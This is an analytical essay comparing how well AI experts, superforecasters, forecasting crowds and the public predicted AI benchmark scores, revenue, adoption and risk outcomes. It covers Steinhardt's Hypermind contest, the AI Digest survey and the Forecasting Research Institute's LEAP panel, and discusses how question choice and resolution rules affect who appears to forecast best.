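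The rules about which results count can matter almost as much. In July 2022, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the MATH record a year later would be 74%, and forecasters on Hypermind predicted 64.1%. The record was 69.6%, so they missed by about 4 and 6 points, which is close to a tie. The paper that set the record also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the question did not allow. Had the rules allowed it, the misses would have been about 6 and 16 points.

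Sometimes nobody runs the test that a question depends on. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt gave a 12% chance that MATH would see no significant progress, partly because the developers of new models might not report a score on it. AI Digest settled its question about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, with results on only five. The score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have scored higher.

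Very high scores can be hard to confirm too. METR, which tests AI agents, estimates the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately. She gave about a one-in-five chance that the figure would become too long to measure precisely. If it does, a person who predicted 100 hours may get no more credit than one who predicted 40.

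### Steinhardt's contest, 2021–2023

Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. His group had created one of them, MATH, and he had co-authored another, MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos. The fourth was a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system, which measures robustness and is closer to safety than to raw ability.

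The forecasters came from Hypermind, which pays people for accurate predictions. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, shared among 60 to 70 people over four years. That is about $20 per person for each year's question, so some may not have tried very hard.

| Benchmark, June 2022 | Hypermind forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
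| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, although Hypermind's software limited how wide those ranges could be. Progress fell short of the crowd's forecast only on the robustness test, so only there would a forecaster have scored better by predicting less progress than the crowd did. If Steinhardt had asked about four robustness tests instead of one, readers might have drawn a different conclusion from the contest about who understands AI.

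Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. In 2021, he had been surprised when Hypermind predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, a level that models reached or nearly reached in 2022. But no researchers had registered forecasts for 2022, so he based his comparison on his own reactions and conversations with colleagues. Other generalists did not obviously do better than Hypermind. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

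For 2023, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU after an hour-long exercise with his research group. He conceded that it was "a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve a forecast. The outcomes, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. Hypermind came close on MATH, but its MMLU forecast as of July 2022 was only 72.5%.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the forecasters as follows:

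1. the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, about equal
2. the AI experts from the 2022 tournament
3. the superforecasters from the same tournament
4. the Hypermind forecasters

This reversed his impression from the year before that experts were worse than forecasters. He suggests that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people think harder about a formal prediction than about a hallway remark.

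The ranking is weak evidence for experts in general. Forecasting platforms took both first and last place, so the difference between the two crowds seems to have mattered at least as much as the difference between experts and superforecasters. The top two forecasts were not independent either, because Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus figure. The tournament's participants had predicted scores for 2024, not 2023, and Steinhardt judged their predictions by how plausible they looked beside Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024. This may have been the best available yardstick, but it made the ranking depend partly on one competitor's forecast.

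A few people with access to unpublished results could also make experts look better at forecasting benchmarks than an ordinary AI researcher would be. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did, but others in his position might have answered it.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

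AI Digest ran its survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and received 421 usable responses. It recruited people through social media, its mailing list and its own networks. Of the respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The respondents therefore represent neither AI experts nor generalists, since many were junior people from a community that expects AI to change the world soon.

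Epoch AI says the survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI's abilities and then to serious risks. That worldview explains most of the questions. Five were about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public concern. The table gives the questions with numerical answers.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
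|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
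| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of lucky timing. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Roughly a third of the respondents answered before it, and pooling the two groups happened to give 40%. If AI Digest had opened the survey a month earlier or later, the same people's forecast would probably have been much less accurate.

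The starting figures that the organisers supplied also influenced the forecasts. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. For revenue, they relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the true combined revenue rate at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would give about $22 billion from Epoch AI's figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the old figure explains much of the underestimate but not all of it.

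Respondents who gave a range were also overconfident about revenue. They were meant to be 80% sure that their range contained the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87% of those for SWE-bench Verified.

The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating to "medium", a 65% chance that it would do the same for models' ability to act on their own, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high". The organisers resolved all three as "yes". The average Brier score is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But in May 2025 the organisers had expected to leave the weapons question unscored, because OpenAI's new system tracks those threats differently. Had they done so, the average would have been a respectable 0.14.

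Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and predicted revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure. Her results go against the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### Does it matter who writes the questions?

The obvious objection to both contests is that people who expect fast progress wrote questions on which fast progress would show up. Question writers may choose topics their side finds important, or they may choose questions they expect their side to forecast better. The first is unavoidable and need not favor anyone's answers. For example, a person who worries about AI taking over AI research will naturally ask about tests of how well AI does that research, but may still predict the scores wrongly.

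Some evidence from the AI Digest survey counts against the charge that its authors chose questions to favor their own side. For the benchmarks and revenue, they asked for a number, so they couldn't set thresholds that suited them. The risk questions did have thresholds, but OpenAI had defined the levels. Respondents who shared the authors' expectations also did not do especially well. On the benchmark questions, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Epoch AI reports this comparison only for the benchmarks, so it can't show which group understood revenue or risk better.

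According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three members of the AI Futures Project who put their names to their forecasts came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That could reflect skill, familiarity with the questions or an outlook that suited them, and colleagues with worse scores may have preferred not to be named. Still, optimism about AI doesn't seem to fully explain their results. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Eli Lifland, who helped write the survey, was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method, and kept his name off the leaderboard.

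The revenue result is ambiguous. It suggests that the authors had not picked a question whose answer their community already knew, since that community was wrong by almost half. But a more sceptical group would probably have predicted less than $16 billion and missed by even more, so the question may still have favored the authors' community over other groups.

The same reasoning applies to the whole survey. A group that forecast lower than the median respondent on every question would have lost to the respondents on at least eight of the ten: RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath, revenue and all three scored risk ratings. It would have won on public concern, and could have won on SWE-bench Verified if its forecast had been only slightly lower.

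Whether that is bias depends on what happened in the areas the survey didn't cover. If AI moved faster than sceptics expected in nearly every respect in 2025, the survey reflected that. If it moved fast on benchmarks and revenue but slowly in areas the survey left out, such as employment or the number of firms using AI, the choice of topics made the sceptics look like worse forecasters than they were.

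There is some evidence that benchmark questions favored optimists regardless of who wrote them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is not tied to the AI 2027 outlook, but the experts it surveyed also underestimated progress. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 on a test of competitive programming, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The period a contest covers probably matters more than who writes its questions. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Sceptics might have won a contest held in those years, even if people who expected rapid progress had written the questions.

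Better evidence about authorship requires comparing the chosen questions with others the authors could have chosen. A researcher could list every benchmark with a published score in December 2024, extend each one's recent trend by a year, and compare the result with the actual score at the end of 2025. If the survey's five benchmarks beat their trends by no more than the others did, the authors chose a subject but didn't favor one side's answers within it. If the five beat their trends by much more, the choice of tests helped the optimists, whether or not anyone intended it. This check wouldn't need new forecasts, but it would miss any test whose developers had stopped reporting scores.

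Rejected draft questions would help to reveal the question writers' intent. Suppose the writers had recorded their own forecasts, and their guesses at the sceptics' forecasts, before deciding which questions to keep. If they mostly kept the questions on which they felt surest of beating the sceptics, they would appear to have chosen questions to favour their own side. That accusation would be hard to make if they kept questions on which they were unsure or expected to lose.

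Researchers could also test for question selection bias by comparing question sets that different authors wrote on the same subject. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini has published about 30 questions on the future of AI, half to be answered with a probability and half with a range. If the same people answered his questions and AI Digest's, researchers could check whether optimists did better on one set than on the other. The sets would need to cover similar topics and the same dates to isolate the effect of the author. Otherwise, a difference might only mean that one author asked more about benchmarks.

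AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, again covering benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. AI progress has not been slow in 2026. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle already seemed clearly too low. A year of slow progress would have been the most informative, because it would have shown whether optimists could still do well on questions written by their own side.

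## A panel that asks about both capabilities and adoption

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which neither Steinhardt's contest nor the AI Digest survey did. It also asks how widely people use AI and how AI affects jobs and safety, so it could show whether one group is better on some kinds of question and worse on others.

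So far it can do this only in part, because benchmark results have come in quickly but most of the questions on which experts and superforecasters clearly disagree won't resolve until 2027 or later. As of early December 2026, the institute doesn't appear to have published any accuracy results for the panel.

### Who answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's paper on the project, describes the first three monthly surveys, or "waves". The respondents were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The organisers wanted experts a policymaker might consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and think tanks, and people on *Time*'s lists of the most influential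 people in AI.

An economist on this panel counts as an expert on every question, including those about mathematics benchmarks, whereas the 2022 tournament counted people as experts only in their own field. The broader definition may not matter much, because the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

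Recruitment skewed the panel, as it had in the 2022 tournament, but less severely. In the first wave, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people the organisers originally set out to recruit. Only 8% worked at top AI laboratories, compared with 18% of the original group. The institute weights the responses to correct for this, and reports that the correction barely changes the results.

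LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. Even so, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, their extra effort may be part of the reason.

### What the panel asks

Each wave has five or six questions, drawn from five categories:

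- inputs to AI, such as investment and electricity;
- capabilities, such as benchmark scores;
- adoption, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI;
- impacts, such as accidents and lost jobs;
- scenarios, which combine many outcomes into one picture of how AI might develop.

The institute takes question ideas from academic papers, policy reports, forecasting sites, the public writings of well-known people in AI, its own earlier studies, an academic advisory board and the panelists. This range is much wider than one research group or website would have, which should make it harder for any one outlook to dominate. The institute's staff still decide which ideas become questions and which questions to drop. They dropped one about AI in school lessons because so many people had misunderstood it.

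Murphy and colleagues compare the groups on 14 questions from the first three waves. Roughly sorted, six are about adoption, four about capabilities, two about inputs, one about impacts and one about scenarios. LEAP also asked about jobs, but the comparison leaves them out. The institute kept only questions where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, and more progress could either raise or lower employment. This rule is sensible for measuring who expects faster progress, but it excludes one of the subjects a finance ministry would care about most.

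Later waves have included more questions about impacts. They have covered hiring, the economy, security, robotics and major risks. The nine waves up to June 2026 contain about 50 questions, with five or six in each. Wave 5, which Good Judgment dates to February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench.

Some questions depend on the panel's own future opinions. In one, panelists predict what percentage of the panel will describe AI progress as slow, as moderate and as rapid at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the paper at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute later corrected the wording, because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and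 otherwise nobody will.

This format could also favor the experts. Another question asks what share of the expert panelists will regard each of several weaknesses, such as poor memory, as a serious limitation of AI in 2030. Experts answering it are predicting the views of their peers, while superforecasters are predicting the views of a profession they don't belong to. If experts did better on such questions, that would be weak evidence that they understand AI better.

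### How much the groups disagree

Experts and superforecasters mostly agree. If you picked one of each at random, the expert would expect faster progress about 55% of the time. The experts disagree much more with one another. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The paper compares the groups by forecast, not by question. A question with three dates and three percentiles supplies nine forecasts, and the 14 questions together supply 68. The reported percentages imply that the groups were statistically indistinguishable on 47 of these, that superforecasters expected less progress on 18, and that they expected more on three. All three came from one question about drug discovery, and six of the 18 came from one about self-driving taxis. A count by question would probably still show general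 agreement, but the percentages depend partly on how many dates the organisers asked about.

The table gives the median forecasts of both groups on some of LEAP's questions, including several from later waves.

| Question | Category | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Capabilities | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which that length reaches 8 hours | Capabilities | 2030 | 2028 |
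| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Adoption | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | Adoption | 25% | 45% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | Inputs | 7% | 6% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers, 2030 | Inputs | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Share of big technology companies' hires with up to a year's experience, 2040 | Impacts | 7.8% | 10% |
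| Chance of a major AI-caused harm event by 2050 | Impacts | 62% | 70% |

Experts don't always expect more from AI than superforecasters do, even within a category. They expect far more self-driving taxis but far fewer AI-discovered drugs. They also expect AI to take two years longer to handle eight-hour software tasks.

Superforecasters' expectations have also moved closer to the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers given in summer 2025 and spring 2026 to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question uses a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a level 7 technology and electricity is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The superforecasters' median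 date for artificial general intelligence in spring 2026 was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

The date of the questions therefore affects any comparison. The 2025 questions may show that experts foresaw AI progress better, while the 2026 questions could show no difference or the reverse, and both results might be correct.

### Benchmarks beat nearly everyone

In summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030. The median member of the public expected 50%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. The other experts' forecasts will remain too low, because the question is about the highest score reached by that date, which can't drop below 94%.

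Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, the competitive programming test, proved wrong even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33% on the hard problems. GPT-5.2 matched that almost immediately, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

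These jumps look less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set GPT-5.2 took had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems and Todd's 53% to eight, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that the earlier models had each solved at most one problem but three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence of who understands AI.

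The forecasts of METR's time horizon were closer. LEAP asked about the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter measure than the 50% version Cotra forecast. It stood at an hour and a half when the survey opened in April 2026. Experts and superforecasters expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year, and the public expected three. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours and thought in October that his forecast was on track. If so, every group's forecast was too low.

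The survey stayed open until May 11, so anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the Mythos result. A similar accident, on a larger scale, made the AI Digest respondents look better on FrontierMath. Seeing the result could matter here because the experts and superforecasters were only six minutes apart.

So LEAP's results do not clearly repeat the experts' lead on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. By 2026, both groups had seen several years of fast progress. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at updating, and they may well have learned from their earlier mistakes.

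### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize question concerned a much bigger achievement than any benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers for all three dates, so the question will probably be of little use for judging which group forecasts better.

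AI seems to have solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Few people had expected even an apparent solution so soon, and Todd had put the chance of success by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts, answering a differently worded question nine months later, gave even odds of a solution by some time in the 2030s. A study that used the surveyed researchers as its experts would have made experts look much worse.

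Even if the solution holds up, it is unclear how the question will officially resolve. The institute does not appear to have announced a resolution. Some panelists gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the money. The one prize awarded so far took more than seven years. Others thought any real contribution from AI would count.

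If the solution is correct and the rules require nothing more, the 2027 question resolves "yes" and a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81. If the rules also require the prize to have been awarded, the question resolves "no", because nobody could receive it before autumn 2028, and the same forecast scores 0.01. A panelist who expected AI to solve the problem but read the rules strictly could therefore score badly or well depending on which reading the institute adopts.

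The choice of reading hardly affects the comparison between experts and superforecasters, because the groups gave nearly the same probabilities. It matters more for individuals, since a quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027 and another quarter gave 20% or more.

### Adoption: hours and revenue

One of LEAP's adoption questions is what share of US working hours people spend using generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). The median expert predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, while the public predicted only 10% for 2030. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4% for 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

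However, the organisers had given panelists the wrong starting figure, about 2%, which came from an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts thought they were predicting that AI use would double in little more than a year. AI use rose by about 40% when measured from the revised midpoint.

On this reading, the experts underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth. If the organisers had shown them 4.1% and they had still predicted a doubling, their forecast of 8.2% would have been too high. The range for 2024 is so wide that it includes the 2025 figure, so we can't be very sure how much AI use grew. I wouldn't treat this question as good evidence that people underestimate adoption.

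The resolution rule is also open to dispute. As quoted on the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, it relies on a future version of a St. Louis Fed study "or a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel". Two reasonable studies could easily produce estimates that are further apart than the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

Revenue is easier to measure, and it grew faster than superforecasters expected. Todd reports that they predicted OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey also predicted too little revenue for 2025, about half the actual figure. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many people thought absurdly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year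 in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and suspects that this was too optimistic. If his figure covers the same companies as the superforecasters' $90 billion, his forecast will be closer only if revenue passes the midpoint, about $158 billion. If forecasts are scored by proportional error instead of dollars, the threshold falls to about $142 billion, so the result would depend on the scoring method if revenue landed between those two figures.

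### Jobs, output and harm

Todd writes that most forecasters, including him, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by this stage, and that it hasn't had one. Both groups can therefore claim to have been right about impacts, but so can anybody who predicted no change. This shared success gives almost no evidence about which group understands the economy better.

Longer-range questions may separate them, though slowly. The median expert predicted that the United States would have 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than at the start of 2025, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The first check is at the start of 2028. The question covers only the number of jobs, so a recession could make a pessimist about AI seem right even if AI had no effect on employment.

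Some of the impact questions will be hard to score even after the outcome is known. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists predicted the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The experts' median forecasts for 2026 were $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. The FBI will publish the 2026 figure long before anyone can tell which scenario occurred. By 2030, at least one set of forecasts will be based on a scenario that didn't happen, and both will be if progress is moderate.

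A question's wording can also exclude events that seem to fit its subject. The same wave included a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

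The gap between adoption and impact can be large even within one occupation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If one forecaster had predicted in 2024 that AI would raise programmers' output by 100% and another had predicted 20%, the first would be closer on coding activity, using the 180% figure. The second would be closer on releases, with an error of 10 percentage points against 70, and downloads seem to favor the second forecaster even more. A question about how much AI helps programmers could reasonably use any of these measures, and its writer might choose coding activity simply because the data are easiest to get.

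This is awkward for any balanced set of questions. If LEAP asked one question about coding activity and one about releases, it could classify the first as adoption and the second as impacts. One forecaster might then seem to understand adoption and the other impacts, but the difference could instead be that one expects large numbers and the other small ones.

### Todd's scorecard

No official results are available, so the most useful attempt to score the panel is Todd's October 2026 article. Looking back over 18 months, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that stretching their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have produced pretty good forecasts.

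Todd has a stake in how these forecasts are judged. He joined LEAP as a panelist in August 2025, a few months after publishing an article arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI makes that article look better. He also chose which questions to discuss. In his favour, he is frank about his own errors, including his forecast on the Millennium Problems, and on most of his questions the outcomes are so far above the forecasts that the low forecasts would probably still have been too low with a different benchmark.

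The choice of questions could matter more for his ranking of the groups. Todd scores himself on five formal LEAP forecasts: FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the METR time horizon, working hours and revenue. Three of these concern capabilities, two concern adoption and none concerns impacts. Progress beat the typical forecast on all five, or seems about to. By the break-even rule, whoever gave the higher forecasts was bound to do better on such a set unless they overshot badly. Results might look quite different on self-driving taxis, electricity and hiring, but those questions haven't resolved.

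The groups' published forecasts also only partly support Todd's ranking. On the METR question, superforecasters' forecasts were very slightly higher than the experts', so they underestimated slightly less. On the Millennium Problems, the groups gave similar answers. Todd may well be right that experts did better overall, since superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts on about a quarter of the comparisons in the first three waves and higher ones on hardly any. But the experts' lead on the outcomes known so far is probably modest, and both groups' errors are much larger than the difference between the groups.

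### Do experts win on benchmarks and generalists on adoption?

Experts may understand the technology better, while generalists better understand how slowly people adopt it, which would reconcile the studies. There is some evidence for the claim about experts. Their forecasts were closer on all four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, and Todd's account also supports the claim, though the METR forecasts don't.

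The second half, that generalists would win by expecting slow adoption, has very little support so far. Revenue has grown faster than they predicted, and working hours also came in above the forecast, though that question may not be very informative. The published figures don't give separate medians for experts and superforecasters on either question, so the results are evidence against low forecasts of adoption but don't show that experts would have done better.

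"Adoption" also covers very different things. A company can sell a chatbot subscription in a minute, but a new drug needs clinical trials and a self-driving taxi needs permission to operate in each city. Panelists seem to have treated these as separate problems. The superforecasters were much more cautious than the experts about taxis but much bolder about drugs, which is hard to explain by a general belief that the world changes slowly.

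The taxi question is probably LEAP's best test of the idea, because the groups disagree widely and the first answers will come for 2027. Self-driving vehicles made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The experts' median for 2030 is 20% and the superforecasters' is 8%, so the experts will be closer if the share passes 14%. One expert supported a high forecast by noting that Waymo, the leading operator, was more than doubling in size every year. If the self-driving share doubled every year from the 2024 figure, it would reach about 17% by the end of 2030, but a single missed doubling would leave it at about 9%, close to the superforecasters' median.

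On AI-discovered drugs, the midpoint is 35% of new drug sales in 2040, and this time the superforecasters win if adoption is fast. If adoption is slow in both industries, or fast in both, each group therefore wins one question. A study that scored only taxis or only drugs could conclude that either group understands adoption better.

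## Experiments in finding questions that divide the groups

The taxi question may help decide between the experts and the superforecasters because they answered it very differently. Avital Morris and her colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute concede that the two groups agreed on many short-range questions in the 2022 tournament, while disagreeing strongly about the catastrophes those questions should have helped to predict. The answers to the questions they agreed on can't show which group is right about 2100.

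The institute then ran two studies to find better questions and published both in 2024. In one, people who disagreed about AI risk searched together for near-term events that would change their minds. In the other, researchers interviewed people one at a time and turned their answers into questions.

### Different forecasts and changed minds

Two groups can give very different forecasts on a question whose answer would barely change their views on AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked a worried group and a sceptical group whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release. The worried group's median forecast was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%, so one group will end up with a much better score. But the answer would not change the median member's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group.

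The groups can also agree on how likely an event is but disagree about how much it would change the risk. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), so the question can't show which group forecasts better. But if the solution did arrive, the median worried participant would cut their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%.

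Researchers call a near-term question a crux if its answer would change somebody's view on a larger dispute. A study of who forecasts AI better needs questions on which the groups' forecasts differ, and these need not be the cruxes that a person needs when deciding how much to worry about AI, since the groups may agree on those.

Some questions would both reduce a disagreement and separate the forecasters' scores. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2030, they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction, and one of them will have a much better score on the growth question.

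### Putting a number on a crux

In an example from Karger and colleagues, somebody worried about AI would learn nothing useful from whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. An event can also be relevant but too unlikely to be worth asking about. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it almost certainly won't happen. A good crux is about an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would make a reasonable difference to the forecaster's estimate if it did.

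Suppose someone puts a risk at 10%. A crux event has a 30% chance of happening, and they would put the risk at 24% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Their estimate then has a 30% chance of rising by 14 percentage points and a 70% chance of falling by 6, so the expected size of the change is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points.

The two possible estimates must average out to the present one (0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%), because someone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

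Counting in percentage points makes sceptics' changes of mind look trivial. Rosenberg and colleagues think that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so they use a logarithmic measure. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use it too. Let *p* be a person's present estimate of the risk, *c* the chance they give the crux event, *p*₁ their estimate if it happens and *p*₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Then

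value of information = *c* × KL(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*p*₀, *p*),

where

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when the two are equal. With base-10 logarithms, the value of information in the example is about 0.018.

That number is hard to interpret without comparing it with the maximum possible value. For someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, finding out for certain whether it would happen would have a value of about 0.141. The crux's value is therefore about 13% of the maximum. The two studies report most of their results as this percentage.

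The calculation depends entirely on the person's own beliefs. One participant gave a 3% risk of catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute values that question at zero, because the participant would still have said 3% after such an attack. Someone else might learn a lot from the attack, and so might this participant if it were more alarming than they had imagined.

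### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

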